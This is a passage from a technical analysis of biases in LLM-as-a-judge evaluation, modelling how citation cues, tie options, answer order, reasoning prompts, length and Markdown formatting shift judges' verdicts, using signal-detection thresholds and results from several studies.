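- In clear conflicts, one answer is correct and the other wrong. The citation is usually on the wrong answer, but some pairs reverse this.
- In pairs with a soft gap, both answers are correct and rest on the same main evidence, but the plain one is slightly more specific. Both human annotators preferred the plain answer in only one of 100 pairs, and ties were the usual human verdict.
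- In pairs with a moderate gap, both final answers are correct, but the cited answer leaves out a necessary piece of support. Both annotators preferred the plain answer in 91 of 100 pairs and called the other nine ties.

In one moderate pair, the question is where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers give Coahuila, Mexico, but only the plain one includes the evidence connecting the Black Seminoles to the group that lives there.

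The five prompts run from L0 to L4. L0 asks which answer is better overall and allows a tie. L1 adds a warning not to prefer an answer merely because it appears to cite sources. L2 tells the judge to ignore citation formatting, length and polish unless they add necessary information. L3 puts correctness first, but lets the judge choose between two correct answers by how complete their support is. L4 requires a tie whenever both final answers are correct, even if one has better support.

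GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash judged every kind of pair. Two open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma 3-12B, judged the moderate gaps.

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer in 85.8% of equivalent HotpotQA pairs, Claude in 50.9% and DeepSeek in 47.2%. No judge chose the plain answer in more than 0.3% of them, and the rest were ties. Length does not explain this preference, because all three judges nearly always rejected padded answers. Source labels mattered most. When Zhao and colleagues added evidence text without labels, GPT-5.5 preferred the plain answer in 83.8% of pairs, but with the full citation display it preferred the cited answer in 74.5%.

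### A tie as the space between two thresholds

A pairwise judge that can declare ties has two thresholds, τ and −τ. Its choice depends on the evidence for the better answer minus the evidence for the worse one. It picks the better answer if this difference is above τ, picks the worse one if it is below −τ, and declares a tie otherwise. Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff describe the same model for taste tests with a "no preference" option in *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol*.

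Let B be the share of verdicts for the better answer and W the share for the worse one. If the difference has a mean of m and a standard deviation of √2, as before, then

B = Φ((m − τ)/√2) and W = Φ((−m − τ)/√2).

Solving for the two unknowns gives

m = (z(B) − z(W))/√2 and τ = −(z(B) + z(W))/√2.

When neither answer has a cue, m is d'. When only the worse answer has a citation, m is d' − b, where b is the cue weight.

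The judge in the earlier example, which ties on 32% of pairs, has an m of 1.53 and a τ of 1, so it picks the better answer 65% of the time and the worse one 4%. If a stricter prompt doubles τ, the judge picks the better answer 37% of the time and the worse one 1%, and it ties on the other 62%.

If a prompt only widened the tie region, neither answer could win more often than before, and the pairs with the smallest differences would become ties first. The prompt would also lower z(B) by the same amount for every kind of pair, whether the gap was soft or moderate.

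The second effect has some support outside TraceJudgeBench. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave judges of news summaries an "Equal" option. The pairs that judges called equal in both presentation orders were more similar than the pairs where they picked a winner.

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces threshold models of ties to Glenn and David in 1960 and Rao and Kupper in 1967, and contrasts them with Davidson's 1970 model. In that paper's account, Davidson's model works like a gate, with the decision to declare a winner separate from the choice of which answer wins. A stricter gate would reduce B and W by the same factor, so the remaining choices would be no more accurate than before. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based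 Chatbots* (2024) considers both kinds of model for ranking chatbots.

### The mildest warning removed the preference for citations

The soft gaps show that the first warning did more than widen the tie region. These are the shares of verdicts under L0 and L1:

| Judge | Plain answer wins | Cited answer wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.3% → 21.5% | 50.5% → 0% | 32.2% → 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% → 19.5% | 10.0% → 0% | 51.5% → 80.5% |
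| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 5.5% → 2.5% | 24.5% → 0% | 70.0% → 97.5% |

GPT-5.5 chose the plain answer more often after the warning, which neither a wider tie region nor a stricter gate can produce. DeepSeek chose both answers less often, but not in the proportions that either explanation predicts. A tie region wide enough to cut the plain answer's wins from 5.5% to 2.5% should have left the cited answer winning about 15% of the time. The gate model predicts 11%, but the cited answer never won. For Claude, widening the tie region alone would have left the cited answer winning about 3% of the time.

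The warning must therefore have changed the evidence as well. If GPT-5.5's true rate of cited wins under L1 was at most 0.5%, m rose from −0.67 to at least 1.3, and τ rose from 0.66 to at least 2.4. A fall of about two standard deviations in the cue weight would explain the change in m. That size is plausible because the cue weight under the ordinary prompt is about 2.1 for Claude and 1.9 for DeepSeek, as measured by m on equivalent pairs, where quality cancels out.

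The data don't show whether the warning overcorrected, because the citation is on the worse answer in every soft and moderate pair. People saw almost no difference between the answers in the soft pairs, yet GPT-5.5 picked the answer without the citation in 21.5% of cases under L1. It may have responded to that answer's more specific reasoning or begun to penalize citations.

### Stricter prompts and moderate gaps

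No cited answer won a soft pair under L1, so L2, L3 and L4 had no bias left to remove on this measure. They did add ties. The table shows the share of verdicts that went to the better answer on moderate gaps. The worse answer never won more than 2%, so nearly all the other verdicts were ties. The last column is for TRACE, a separate two-call protocol.

| Judge | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
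| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 2.0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 91.0% | 71.5% | 11.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 96.5% | 82.5% | 79.0% | 15.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 97.5% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 25.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 100.0% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 43.0% | 52.0% | 96.5% |

Claude fell to 71.5% under L3 because 57 of 200 verdicts changed from the better answer to a tie. L3 explicitly allows the judge to choose the better-supported answer, so following the instruction doesn't explain the drop.

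We can't tell from the moderate gaps alone whether the tie region widened (τ rose) or the judge perceived a smaller difference (m fell). The judge made almost no wrong choices at these gaps, so W is close to zero and the data determine only m − τ. For Claude, m − τ fell by about two standard deviations between L1 and L3. τ could have risen by that amount, m could have fallen by that amount, or each could have changed by less.

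We can calculate d' and c by comparing the soft and moderate gaps. We treat choosing the plain answer as the judge's "yes" response, which is a hit on a moderate gap and a false alarm on a soft one, and apply the usual formulas. Both measures are in units of the spread of the difference in evidence. A false alarm here is only a departure from the usual human verdict, because the plain answer in a soft pair is slightly better by design.

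| Judge | Prompt | Plain chosen, moderate gap | Plain chosen, soft gap | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | L1 | 100.0% | 21.5% | 3.6 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | L2 | 99.0% | 0.5% | 4.9 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | L3 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | L1 | 97.5% | 19.5% | 2.8 | −0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | L2 | 91.0% | 7.0% | 2.8 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | L3 | 71.5% | 1.5% | 2.7 | +0.8 |
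| DeepSeek V4-Flash | L1 | 96.5% | 2.5% | 3.8 | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | L2 | 82.5% | 2.0% | 3.0 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | L3 | 79.0% | 1.0% | 3.1 | +0.8 |

Claude's results are close to a pure shift in criterion, since d' stayed between 2.7 and 2.8 while c rose by about 1.35. But the shift may not have come from a wider tie region. If L1 had made Claude penalise citations and L3 had removed that penalty, Claude would also have chosen the plain answer less often, because the citation is always on the other answer. Testing pairs with the citation on the better-supported answer would distinguish the two explanations.

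GPT-5.5 lost almost no accuracy on the moderate gaps under the stricter prompts. Under L2 it called a tie on 99.5% of the soft gaps and still chose the better answer in 99% of the moderate ones. Its apparent gain in d' is uncertain because its perfect score under L1 limits how high the L1 estimate can go.

DeepSeek's d' fell by about 0.7, though the soft-gap rates come from only a few verdicts. The FinQA pairs give stronger evidence that a uniform widening does not fit this judge. In these 50 pairs, the worse answer reaches the same number but skips a step of the calculation. DeepSeek chose the better answer at least 88% of the time under L0 to L2 but only 46% under L3, so z(B) fell by at least 1.3. On the HotpotQA moderate gaps, the same change from L2 to L3 lowered z(B) by only 0.1. L3 seems to have made DeepSeek give less weight to a missing calculation step. Claude lost more than DeepSeek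 on HotpotQA but still chose the better answer in 94% of the FinQA comparisons under L3.

### Did the ties fall on the closest pairs?

If a judge's tie region widens, the closest pairs should become ties first. Zhao and colleagues compared the judges' ties on moderate-gap pairs with the human annotators' ties. Under L3, Claude tied on 42 of the 100 pairs, five of which the annotators had also marked as ties, for a tie precision of 0.119. DeepSeek tied on 33, five of which were also human ties, for a precision of 0.152.

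Precision was bound to be low because only nine of the 100 pairs were human ties. A judge that tied on 42 pairs could not have a precision above 0.21, and one that chose its ties at random would average 0.09. Claude tied on five of the nine human ties (56%) and on 37 of the other 91 pairs (41%). This is a slight tendency to tie where people did, but nine pairs are too few to establish it. The low precision still matters, because people had a clear preference in those 37 pairs.

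Many of the ties also depended on the order of the answers. Claude's 57 tied verdicts were spread over 42 pairs, so it tied in both orders on 15 pairs and in only one order on 27. Either borderline evidence or a bias toward one position would produce this pattern. These are ties the judge itself declared, unlike those an evaluator creates by discarding verdicts that flip when the answers are swapped.

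The effect of a tie depends on how the developer handles it. A developer who must pick one answer and settles ties by a coin toss would choose the better answer about 86% of the time using Claude's L3 verdicts, and 51% using GPT-5.5's L4 verdicts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found a similar problem in a judge that scored answers separately and used only about 20 scores. Asking it to compare the answers directly cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised its effective accuracy from 60.5% to 80.6%. In that case, the judge could express preferences that its coarse scores had hidden.

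### An endpoint that changes the question

L4 produced the most extreme results. Under it, the three commercial judges chose the better answer on only 2% to 15% of the moderate gaps. But L4 lists "support-chain detail" among the differences that do not justify a preference, so a judge that followed it perfectly would declare a tie on every moderate gap, even if it clearly detected the missing support. GPT-5.5's 98% tie rate is therefore better evidence that it followed the instruction than that it became less discerning. Zhao and colleagues describe L4 as a stress test and don't recommend using it.

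A test of different wordings supports this interpretation. Claude chose the better FinQA answer 91% to 95% of the time under three paraphrases that kept the meaning of L2 or L3. When a fourth version required a tie whenever the final answers matched, Claude tied every time. Gemma tied less often under L4 than under L3, which also shows that the five prompts do not lie on a single scale.

Accuracy held up much better on clear conflicts. Zhao and colleagues report at least 93.0% across the commercial settings, but the detailed rates (97.7% for GPT-5.5, 98.0% for Claude and 93.0% for DeepSeek) come from a two-call protocol, not from L4. Even high accuracy under L4 would fit both explanations. The difference between a correct answer and a wrong one may be large enough to fall outside even a wide tie region, and a judge that had stopped considering support altogether could still compare the final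 answers.

### TRACE and the information that remains

TRACE, the two-call protocol, avoids the loss on moderate gaps. In the first call, the model rewrites both answers as records with fixed fields for the final answer, supporting facts, reasoning links, missing or weakened support, unsupported claims and remaining uncertainty. The records leave out source titles, citation markers and other signs of where the evidence came from. In the second call, the model receives only the task and these records, and chooses the better record or declares a tie.

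With TRACE, the five judges chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of the moderate comparisons, and none chose the worse one. The three commercial judges also scored 98% to 100% on FinQA. The judges could evidently detect the missing support when the procedure included a check for it, so a lack of ability did not cause their ties under the strict prompts.

This supports the criterion reading less than it first appears to. All five judges had already chosen the better answer at least 99.5% of the time under L0, so there was little doubt that they could detect the gap. It is unclear whether they still detected it while following L3. TRACE replaces both the prompt and the text being judged, so it doesn't measure the evidence available under L3.

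The first call may also do much of the grading. In a moderate pair, the worse answer is worse because it lacks some support, and the record has a field for missing support. The model fills in both records in a single call, so it can compare the original answers, including their citations, as it writes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this first step can do part of the quality assessment. Removing the missing-support field, or writing each record in a separate call, would show how much the second step contributes.

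A more direct test would be to make the judge choose an answer after every tie under L3. It should pick the better answer in nearly all the tied pairs if the instruction only widened the tie region, and perform close to chance if the instruction removed the evidence.

TRACE uses about four times as many tokens as a single call and costs more than five times as much. For GPT-5.5 it offers almost no advantage, since L2 and L3 already reached 99% on moderate gaps without rewarding citations on the soft ones. It can also bring back some of the bias. In a separate test, the judges compared complete answers with and without citations 400 times. TRACE cut the cited version's wins from 371 to none for GPT-5.5 and from 147 to one for Claude, but raised them from four to 23 for DeepSeek.

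### Identical answers as a test for false alarms

Human annotators had to establish which gaps in TraceJudgeBench were real. A simpler check, which needs no annotators, is to show the judge the same answer twice and count any preference as a false alarm. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (June 2026), Usami, Hara and colleagues call the rate of such preferences dark current, after the current that flows through a light sensor in darkness. They tested three open models on 120 comparisons of empty, blank or identical answers.

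They also built answers from checklists of required points. In some pairs, both answers covered the same points in different words. In others, one answer covered everything in the other plus one to five more points.

| Judge | Preference between identical or empty answers | Preference between rewordings | Better answer chosen, one extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.7% | 100% | 61% |
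| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 25.8% | 94% |

Qwen2.5-14B declared a tie on every pair of identical answers but almost never between two rewordings. In 53% of the reworded pairs it chose the same position in both orders, so its preference did not depend on the wording. Zhao and colleagues' judges show a similar gap. Claude tied on all 1,200 comparisons of identical plain answers and DeepSeek on all 400, yet each chose the cited answer in about half of the equivalent pairs under the ordinary prompt.

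The threshold model explains why the test is so easy to pass. If a judge is deterministic and has no position bias, two identical texts produce a difference of exactly zero, which falls within even a very narrow tie region. The test can reveal position bias or random noise, but it provides little evidence of how the judge will treat two different texts of equal quality.

People are different, because their perception is noisy. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave consumers pairs of identical potato crisps. Only about 30% said they had no preference. Offering two or three "no preference" options instead of one raised this share to as much as 60%. Since the crisps were identical, m was zero throughout, and the change corresponds to τ rising from about 0.5 to 1.2. This is a clear case of a moving threshold, because only the answer options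 changed.

*A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test* (Bi, Lee and O'Mahony, 2015) combines such placebo pairs with pairs that really differ to estimate the tie region and the difference together. For language models, rewordings are a better placebo than identical texts. Usami and colleagues' data allow a rough version of this calculation for a strict prompt, which told Qwen2.5-32B to declare a tie when answers differed only in wording or style. The share of reworded pairs in which the model preferred one version fell from 25.8% to zero. When the better answer had one extra point, correct choices fell from 94% to 50%, with ties making up the rest. Correct choices stayed at 100% when it had five extra points.

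If we ignore position, the original prompt gives a τ of 1.6 and an m of 3.8 for one extra point. Under the strict prompt, half of the verdicts were ties and none were wrong, so τ and m must be about equal. If both were 3.8, that would fit all the results, including the lack of any preference between rewordings. But with zero preferences in 120 comparisons, the true rate could be as high as 3.1%, and then τ and m would both be about 3.1. The strict prompt may therefore have left m unchanged or reduced it by as much as 0.7.

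In June, Usami and colleagues concluded that "prompting moves the criterion, not the resolution". A later revision withdraws the claim that the criterion moved without a loss of resolution. Half of the smallest real differences became ties, and the experiment was too small to show that the underlying evidence was unaffected.

The revision also shows that a judge's results can depend on what else is in the prompt. Qwen3.8 correctly declared a tie on every pair of programs that did the same thing. When the prompt also displayed a faulty third program that was not allowed to win, the share of ties fell to 85.9%, or to 96.9% with a strict instruction. On pairs with one correct and one faulty program, displaying another correct program raised Qwen3.8's accuracy from 92.2% to 98.4% under both instructions. The strict instruction thus prevented most of the false preferences between equivalent programs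 without reducing the number of correct choices. However, the test covered only 32 tasks, and the differences between the correct and faulty programs may have been too large for a wider tie region to hide.

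## Swapping the order of answers, rubrics and step-by-step reasoning

In the most common corrections, the evaluator shows the judge the answers in both orders, gives it a rubric, or makes it reason before the verdict, without naming a bias. *Judging the Judges*, which Sadman Kabir Soumik published in April 2026 and revised in June, compares nine such strategies, including the plain prompt, on five judges. It reports two large gains for Claude Sonnet 4, which are good candidates for a real improvement in sensitivity.

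The judges compared 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes, and 200 from LLMBar, where one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. They could answer A, B or tie, and a verdict counted as right only if it matched the label. Human voters had called 97 of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while LLMBar has no ties.

In the swap strategy, the judge sees each pair in both orders, and two conflicting verdicts become a tie. The rubric asks for marks from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. The reasoning prompt requires a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The combined strategy merges the rubric and the reasoning into one prompt and runs it in both orders. These are the shares of correct verdicts:

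| Judge | Benchmark | Plain | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MT-Bench | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | MT-Bench | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | MT-Bench | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MT-Bench | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
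| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLMBar | 83.5% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | LLMBar | 74.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | LLMBar | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | LLMBar | 66.5% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLMBar | 80.0% | 78.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

### How swapping turns a position bias into ties

Let e be the judge's evidence for the better answer minus its evidence for the worse one, and let κ be its lean toward the first position. The judge picks the better answer if e + κ is above zero when that answer comes first, and if e − κ is above zero when it comes second. If e is the same in both calls, the judge picks the better answer twice when e is above |κ|, picks the worse one twice when e is below −|κ|, and picks a different answer in each call when e is in between.

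Calling every contradiction a tie therefore produces the two-threshold judge described earlier, with τ equal to |κ|. The lean no longer favours either position, but it still determines how many pairs end in a tie.

The biased judge from the opening example, with a d' of 1.53 and a κ of 0.79, is right in 82.5% of single calls. When it judges each pair in both orders, it is right on 70% of pairs, wrong on 5% and tied on 25%. Each tie contains one right verdict and one wrong one, so ties discard equal numbers of both. Counting ties as errors lowers accuracy by half the share of ties, to 70%, although the evidence is unchanged. Giving ties half credit brings accuracy back to 82.5%.

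The added ties explain most of the points lost on LLMBar. On MT-Bench, swapping raised Llama's ties from 14 to 67, an increase equal to 13% of the pairs. At the same rate, Llama would be expected to lose 6.6 points on LLMBar, and it lost 6.5. Claude's expected loss was 4.1 points, and it lost 4.0. Gemini Pro and GPT-4o lost about two points more than expected, and Gemini Flash about three points less. There is little sign that swapping made any judge less discerning.

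On MT-Bench, unlike on LLMBar, a tie created by swapping can match the human verdict. A tie that matches corrects an error, while one that doesn't spoils a correct verdict about half the time. Swapping therefore raises agreement with people if they see a tie in more than a third of the pairs on which the judge contradicts itself. For Llama, swapping corrected 26 verdicts and spoiled 14, about what we would expect if half of its 53 extra ties matched human ones.

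When the evaluator's verdict changes with the order of the answers, it can be asked to choose between them instead of declaring a tie. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, which introduced LLMBar. They gave GPT-4 its two conflicting analyses and asked for a final decision. On the adversarial pairs, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning was right 76.6% of the time and contradicted itself on 12.4% of the pairs. Adding the final decision raised accuracy to 80.1%. If the consistent verdicts stayed the same, GPT-4 settled over three-quarters of its contradictions correctly, compared with half for a coin toss. Merely cancelling a lean toward one position could not have done this, so the extra call probably used information that a forced tie discards.

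### Position bias that identical answers don't reveal

Soumik calls position bias negligible because the judges' preference for the first slot never exceeded 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. However, that test used pairs of identical answers. Claude and DeepSeek also passed this easy check in Zhao and colleagues' study, but the order still affected their verdicts once one answer had citations. Soumik's own swap results show that every judge's verdict depended on the order for some real pairs.

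Other judges lean much more strongly toward one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined 908 comparisons of news summaries on which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict changed when the order was swapped. The model chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of them, and whichever came first both times in one. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found contradictory verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B.

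The lean can also depend on the layout of the prompt. Zarei and colleagues placed a news article either before or after two summaries of it. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of the pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. When the article came last, it did so on 7% and 26% of the pairs, respectively. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. An estimate of κ from one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

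Averaging the two orders removes the lean from a ranking but leaves the judge looking less discerning than it is. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, a method for ranking models from judges' comparisons, worked out the size of this effect. Let D be the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the probability that it picks the second. For answers of similar quality, leaving position out of the model multiplies the estimated sensitivity by about

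1 − D².

A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so its estimated sensitivity is 36% of the true value. The formula closely predicted this loss in 15 real judges, and the loss persists even when each pair appears equally often in both orders. On MT-Bench, adding a position term moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 to first place, where human voters also ranked it. An evaluator who drops judges with low estimated sensitivity may be dropping some that can tell good answers from bad ones but strongly favor one position.

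### The ties that Claude stopped declaring

Reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87% (from 148 correct verdicts to 174). Since every tie on LLMBar counts as an error, Claude could have improved just by declaring fewer ties. Soumik gives no tie counts for LLMBar, but on MT-Bench, reasoning cut Claude's ties from 98 to 14 out of 400.

The table applies the two-threshold formulas to three possible sets of verdicts under the plain prompt, all with the published accuracy. The last row assumes that Claude still tied on 3% of the pairs when it reasoned. As before, m is the average evidence in favour of the better answer, and τ is the size of the difference needed to avoid a tie.

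| Prompt | Right | Tie | Wrong | m | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, few ties | 74% | 2% | 24% | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Plain, more ties | 74% | 13% | 13% | 1.25 | 0.34 |
| Plain, many ties | 74% | 22% | 4% | 1.69 | 0.78 |
| Reasoning | 87% | 3% | 10% | 1.70 | 0.11 |

Reasoning greatly increased the evidence in favour of the better answer if Claude tied on 2% of the LLMBar pairs under the plain prompt, but only narrowed the tie region if it tied on 22%. Claude's tie rate on MT-Bench was 24.5%. Its rate on LLMBar may have been lower because the labels are more clear-cut, but a large part of the gain could still come from ties.

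Results from the other judges support this reading. Each judge declared a tie on at most 4% of the MT-Bench pairs under the plain prompt, so reasoning could remove few ties. Reasoning raised their LLMBar accuracy by zero to four points, and none of these gains is statistically significant.

On MT-Bench, the published counts also show how many right verdicts each correction spoiled:

| Judge | Correction | Verdicts corrected | Verdicts spoiled | Ties |
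|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 62 | 33 | 98 → 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Combined | 69 | 23 | 98 → 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Swap | 31 | 12 | 17 → 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Combined | 47 | 17 | 17 → 65 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Combined | 45 | 27 | 14 → 80 |
| GPT-4o | Combined | 42 | 39 | 14 → 83 |

GPT-4o's agreement changed by less than one point, even though 81 of its verdicts switched between right and wrong.

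Whether reasoning made Claude more discerning on MT-Bench depends on how many of its ties matched human ties. If Claude's ties were spread at random, only about 24 of its 98 ties under the plain prompt matched human ones. On pairs where both Claude and the human voters chose a winner, Claude would then have been right 91% of the time under the plain prompt and 88% after reasoning, so the whole gain would have come from picking winners in pairs it had previously called ties. If half of its ties matched human ones under both prompts, accuracy on pairs where both chose a winner would have risen from 72% to 86%, a real improvement in discernment.

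Ties can hide usable preferences. In Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, GPT-4o's most likely scores for two answers were equal on 17% of the pairs in the RewardBench benchmark. The average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability GPT-4o assigned to each, favoured the correct answer in 72% of these tied pairs.

The combined strategy did better still with Claude, reaching 69.5% on MT-Bench compared with 58.8% for swapping alone. Its tie rate was also much lower, at 12.5% against 32.8%. Judging by the counts, Claude had stopped declaring ties of its own, while the number of contradictions between the two orders was probably about the same. Swapping added 33 ties to the 98 that Claude already declared under the plain prompt, and the combined strategy had 36 more ties than reasoning alone. Soumik's explanation is instead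 that the stronger prompt makes Claude's verdicts more consistent between the two orders. The other four judges returned at least as many ties under the combined strategy as under swapping.

By a rough calculation, reasoning and extra ties could account for most of Claude's 46 additional correct verdicts under the combined strategy. Reasoning alone added 29. If half of the 36 further ties matched human ties, as Llama's seem to have done, they would add about nine more. The remaining eight verdicts, or two percentage points, could be due to chance or the rubric. Calling ties on pairs that people also find close is useful, but it is different from choosing the better answer more reliably.

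Zarei and colleagues found an even clearer shift from winners to ties. Their judges compared summaries on four criteria, with or without an "Equal" option and a written analysis beforehand. Using both cut the share of inconsistent verdicts by 44% to 65%, but the judges then named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, down from 37% to 73% with the analysis alone. In more than half of the comparisons, they answered "Equal" both times. Without human labels, we can't tell whether those summaries were equally good.

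Offering an "Equal" option can affect a judge's verdicts even when the judge almost never chooses it. When the article came first and the prompt asked for an overall preference, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "Equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs. Yet its inconsistent verdicts rose from 53% to 70% with the option, because it chose the first summary more often.

### When reasoning helps a judge that has to choose

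*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small Qwen3 models as judges on three benchmarks of paired answers, with their built-in reasoning switched on and off. The judges had to pick one answer from each pair. Reasoning improved accuracy most in mathematics and coding, where a judge can check each step. It helped little with safety and factual knowledge, and sometimes lowered accuracy by introducing irrelevant considerations. The gains in mathematics and coding are better evidence of increased sensitivity than Claude's gains, because each model was compared with itself and could not improve by declaring fewer ties.

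Wang and colleagues gave half credit for ties, so a judge gained little by avoiding them. When Llama-3.1-8B had to name the better of two answers, brief reasoning raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 58.9% to 68.9%. For GPT-4o, reasoning lowered it from 89.7% to 88.4%. When the judges gave scores and the researchers averaged the possible scores by their probability, reasoning made results worse in 30 of 40 cases. A judge that has written out one line of argument gives nearly all the probability to a single score, so the average no longer reveals slight preferences, even if the argument is sound.

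LLMBar results are also hard to interpret, because most of its pairs favour a judge that penalises polished writing. Zeng and colleagues collected 100 natural pairs and 319 adversarial ones. For many of the adversarial pairs, a weaker model answered the real instruction and a stronger model answered a similar but different one, so the wrong answer tends to be better written. They then removed most pairs that were easy for ChatGPT-based judges. If reasoning made Claude give less credit for good writing, or even penalise it, accuracy would rise without any gain in d', as on other one-sided benchmarks.

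In 2023, step-by-step reasoning had the opposite effect on GPT-4, lowering its accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues observed that GPT-4 often favoured the more polished answer in its written analyses. Accuracy on the natural pairs barely changed (95.5% compared with 94.5%). This pattern fits a larger cue weight better than a general loss of discernment.

A rubric's effect depends heavily on its criteria. A list of rules that prioritized honest execution of the instruction raised GPT-4's adversarial accuracy from 73.1% to 80.8%. Soumik's rubric, which lowered Llama's accuracy on LLMBar by eight points, rewards clarity, completeness and depth but doesn't mention following the instruction. A polished wrong answer may well score highly on those criteria. Changing the rubric therefore partly changes what the judge is asked to assess, as the long grading prompt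 did in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment.

### Padded and truncated answers

Soumik's controlled pairs include a better test of length bias than the one-sided benchmarks. In 50 pairs, a model expanded an answer without adding new facts, so an unbiased judge should declare a tie. In another 25, a program cut an answer from about 485 words to about 182, and the longer version is better because it is complete.

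If padding leaves quality unchanged, the expanded pairs measure the cue weight b alone. In the truncated pairs, the better answer is also the longer one, so they measure d' + b. A judge that had begun to penalise length would prefer the shorter answer in the expanded pairs and might also choose truncated answers. The table gives the share of expanded pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter, followed by accuracy on the truncated pairs. Each cell lists results for the plain prompt, reasoning and the combined strategy, in that order.

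| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Accuracy on truncated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 → +0.40 → +0.32 | 100% → 100% → 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 → +0.06 → +0.14 | 100% → 96% → 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 → +0.26 → +0.28 | 96% → 92% → 96% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 → +0.46 → +0.56 | 88% → 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 → +0.32 → +0.36 | 100% → 96% → 96% |

Neither correction reduced length bias in general. Both seem to have created a preference for longer answers in GPT-4o, which had almost none under the plain prompt. Claude's preference changed direction, though with 50 pairs this could be chance. Fewer ties would exaggerate an existing preference but could not reverse it.

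This could also explain Claude's higher agreement on MT-Bench. If the human voters tended to prefer longer answers, a judge that began to reward length would agree with them more often without getting better at recognising quality.

The design has some weaknesses. In 16 of the 50 expanded pairs, the model's "expansion" was shorter than the original, so the longer answer was not the padded one. Mechanical cuts are also easy to notice, so most judges score at or near 100% on the truncated pairs, where one verdict changes the score by four points. The design also has no pairs in which the longer answer is clearly worse. Adding such pairs would measure d' − b, and their difficulty could be adjusted to keep the judges from scoring near 100%.

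### Formatting bias under the same corrections

Formatting had a larger effect than length or position. Soumik compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown, with headings, lists and bold type, and put each version first in half of the trials. Claude's preference for the formatted version was 0.68 on the same scale from −1 to 1. It fell to 0.49 with reasoning but rose to 0.73 under the combined strategy, which also includes reasoning. Gemini Pro's preference fell from 0.76 to 0.60 with reasoning and was 0.74 under the combined strategy.

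If Claude never declared a tie on these pairs, a score of 0.68 means it chose Markdown 84% of the time, which corresponds to a cue weight of 1.4. Reasoning would have lowered this weight to 0.9, and the combined strategy would have raised it to 1.6. The rubric may have cancelled the benefit of reasoning because it required a mark for clarity. The changes may also partly reflect ties, since a judge that declares ties more often has a score closer to zero.

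A preference for Markdown could be legitimate if it made answers easier to read. Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while Claude chose it 83% of the time and Gemini Pro 97%. Under the plain prompt, Claude always chose Markdown for mathematics and factual questions but had no overall preference in creative writing. Removing the average bias could therefore leave a bias towards formatting on one subject and against it on another.

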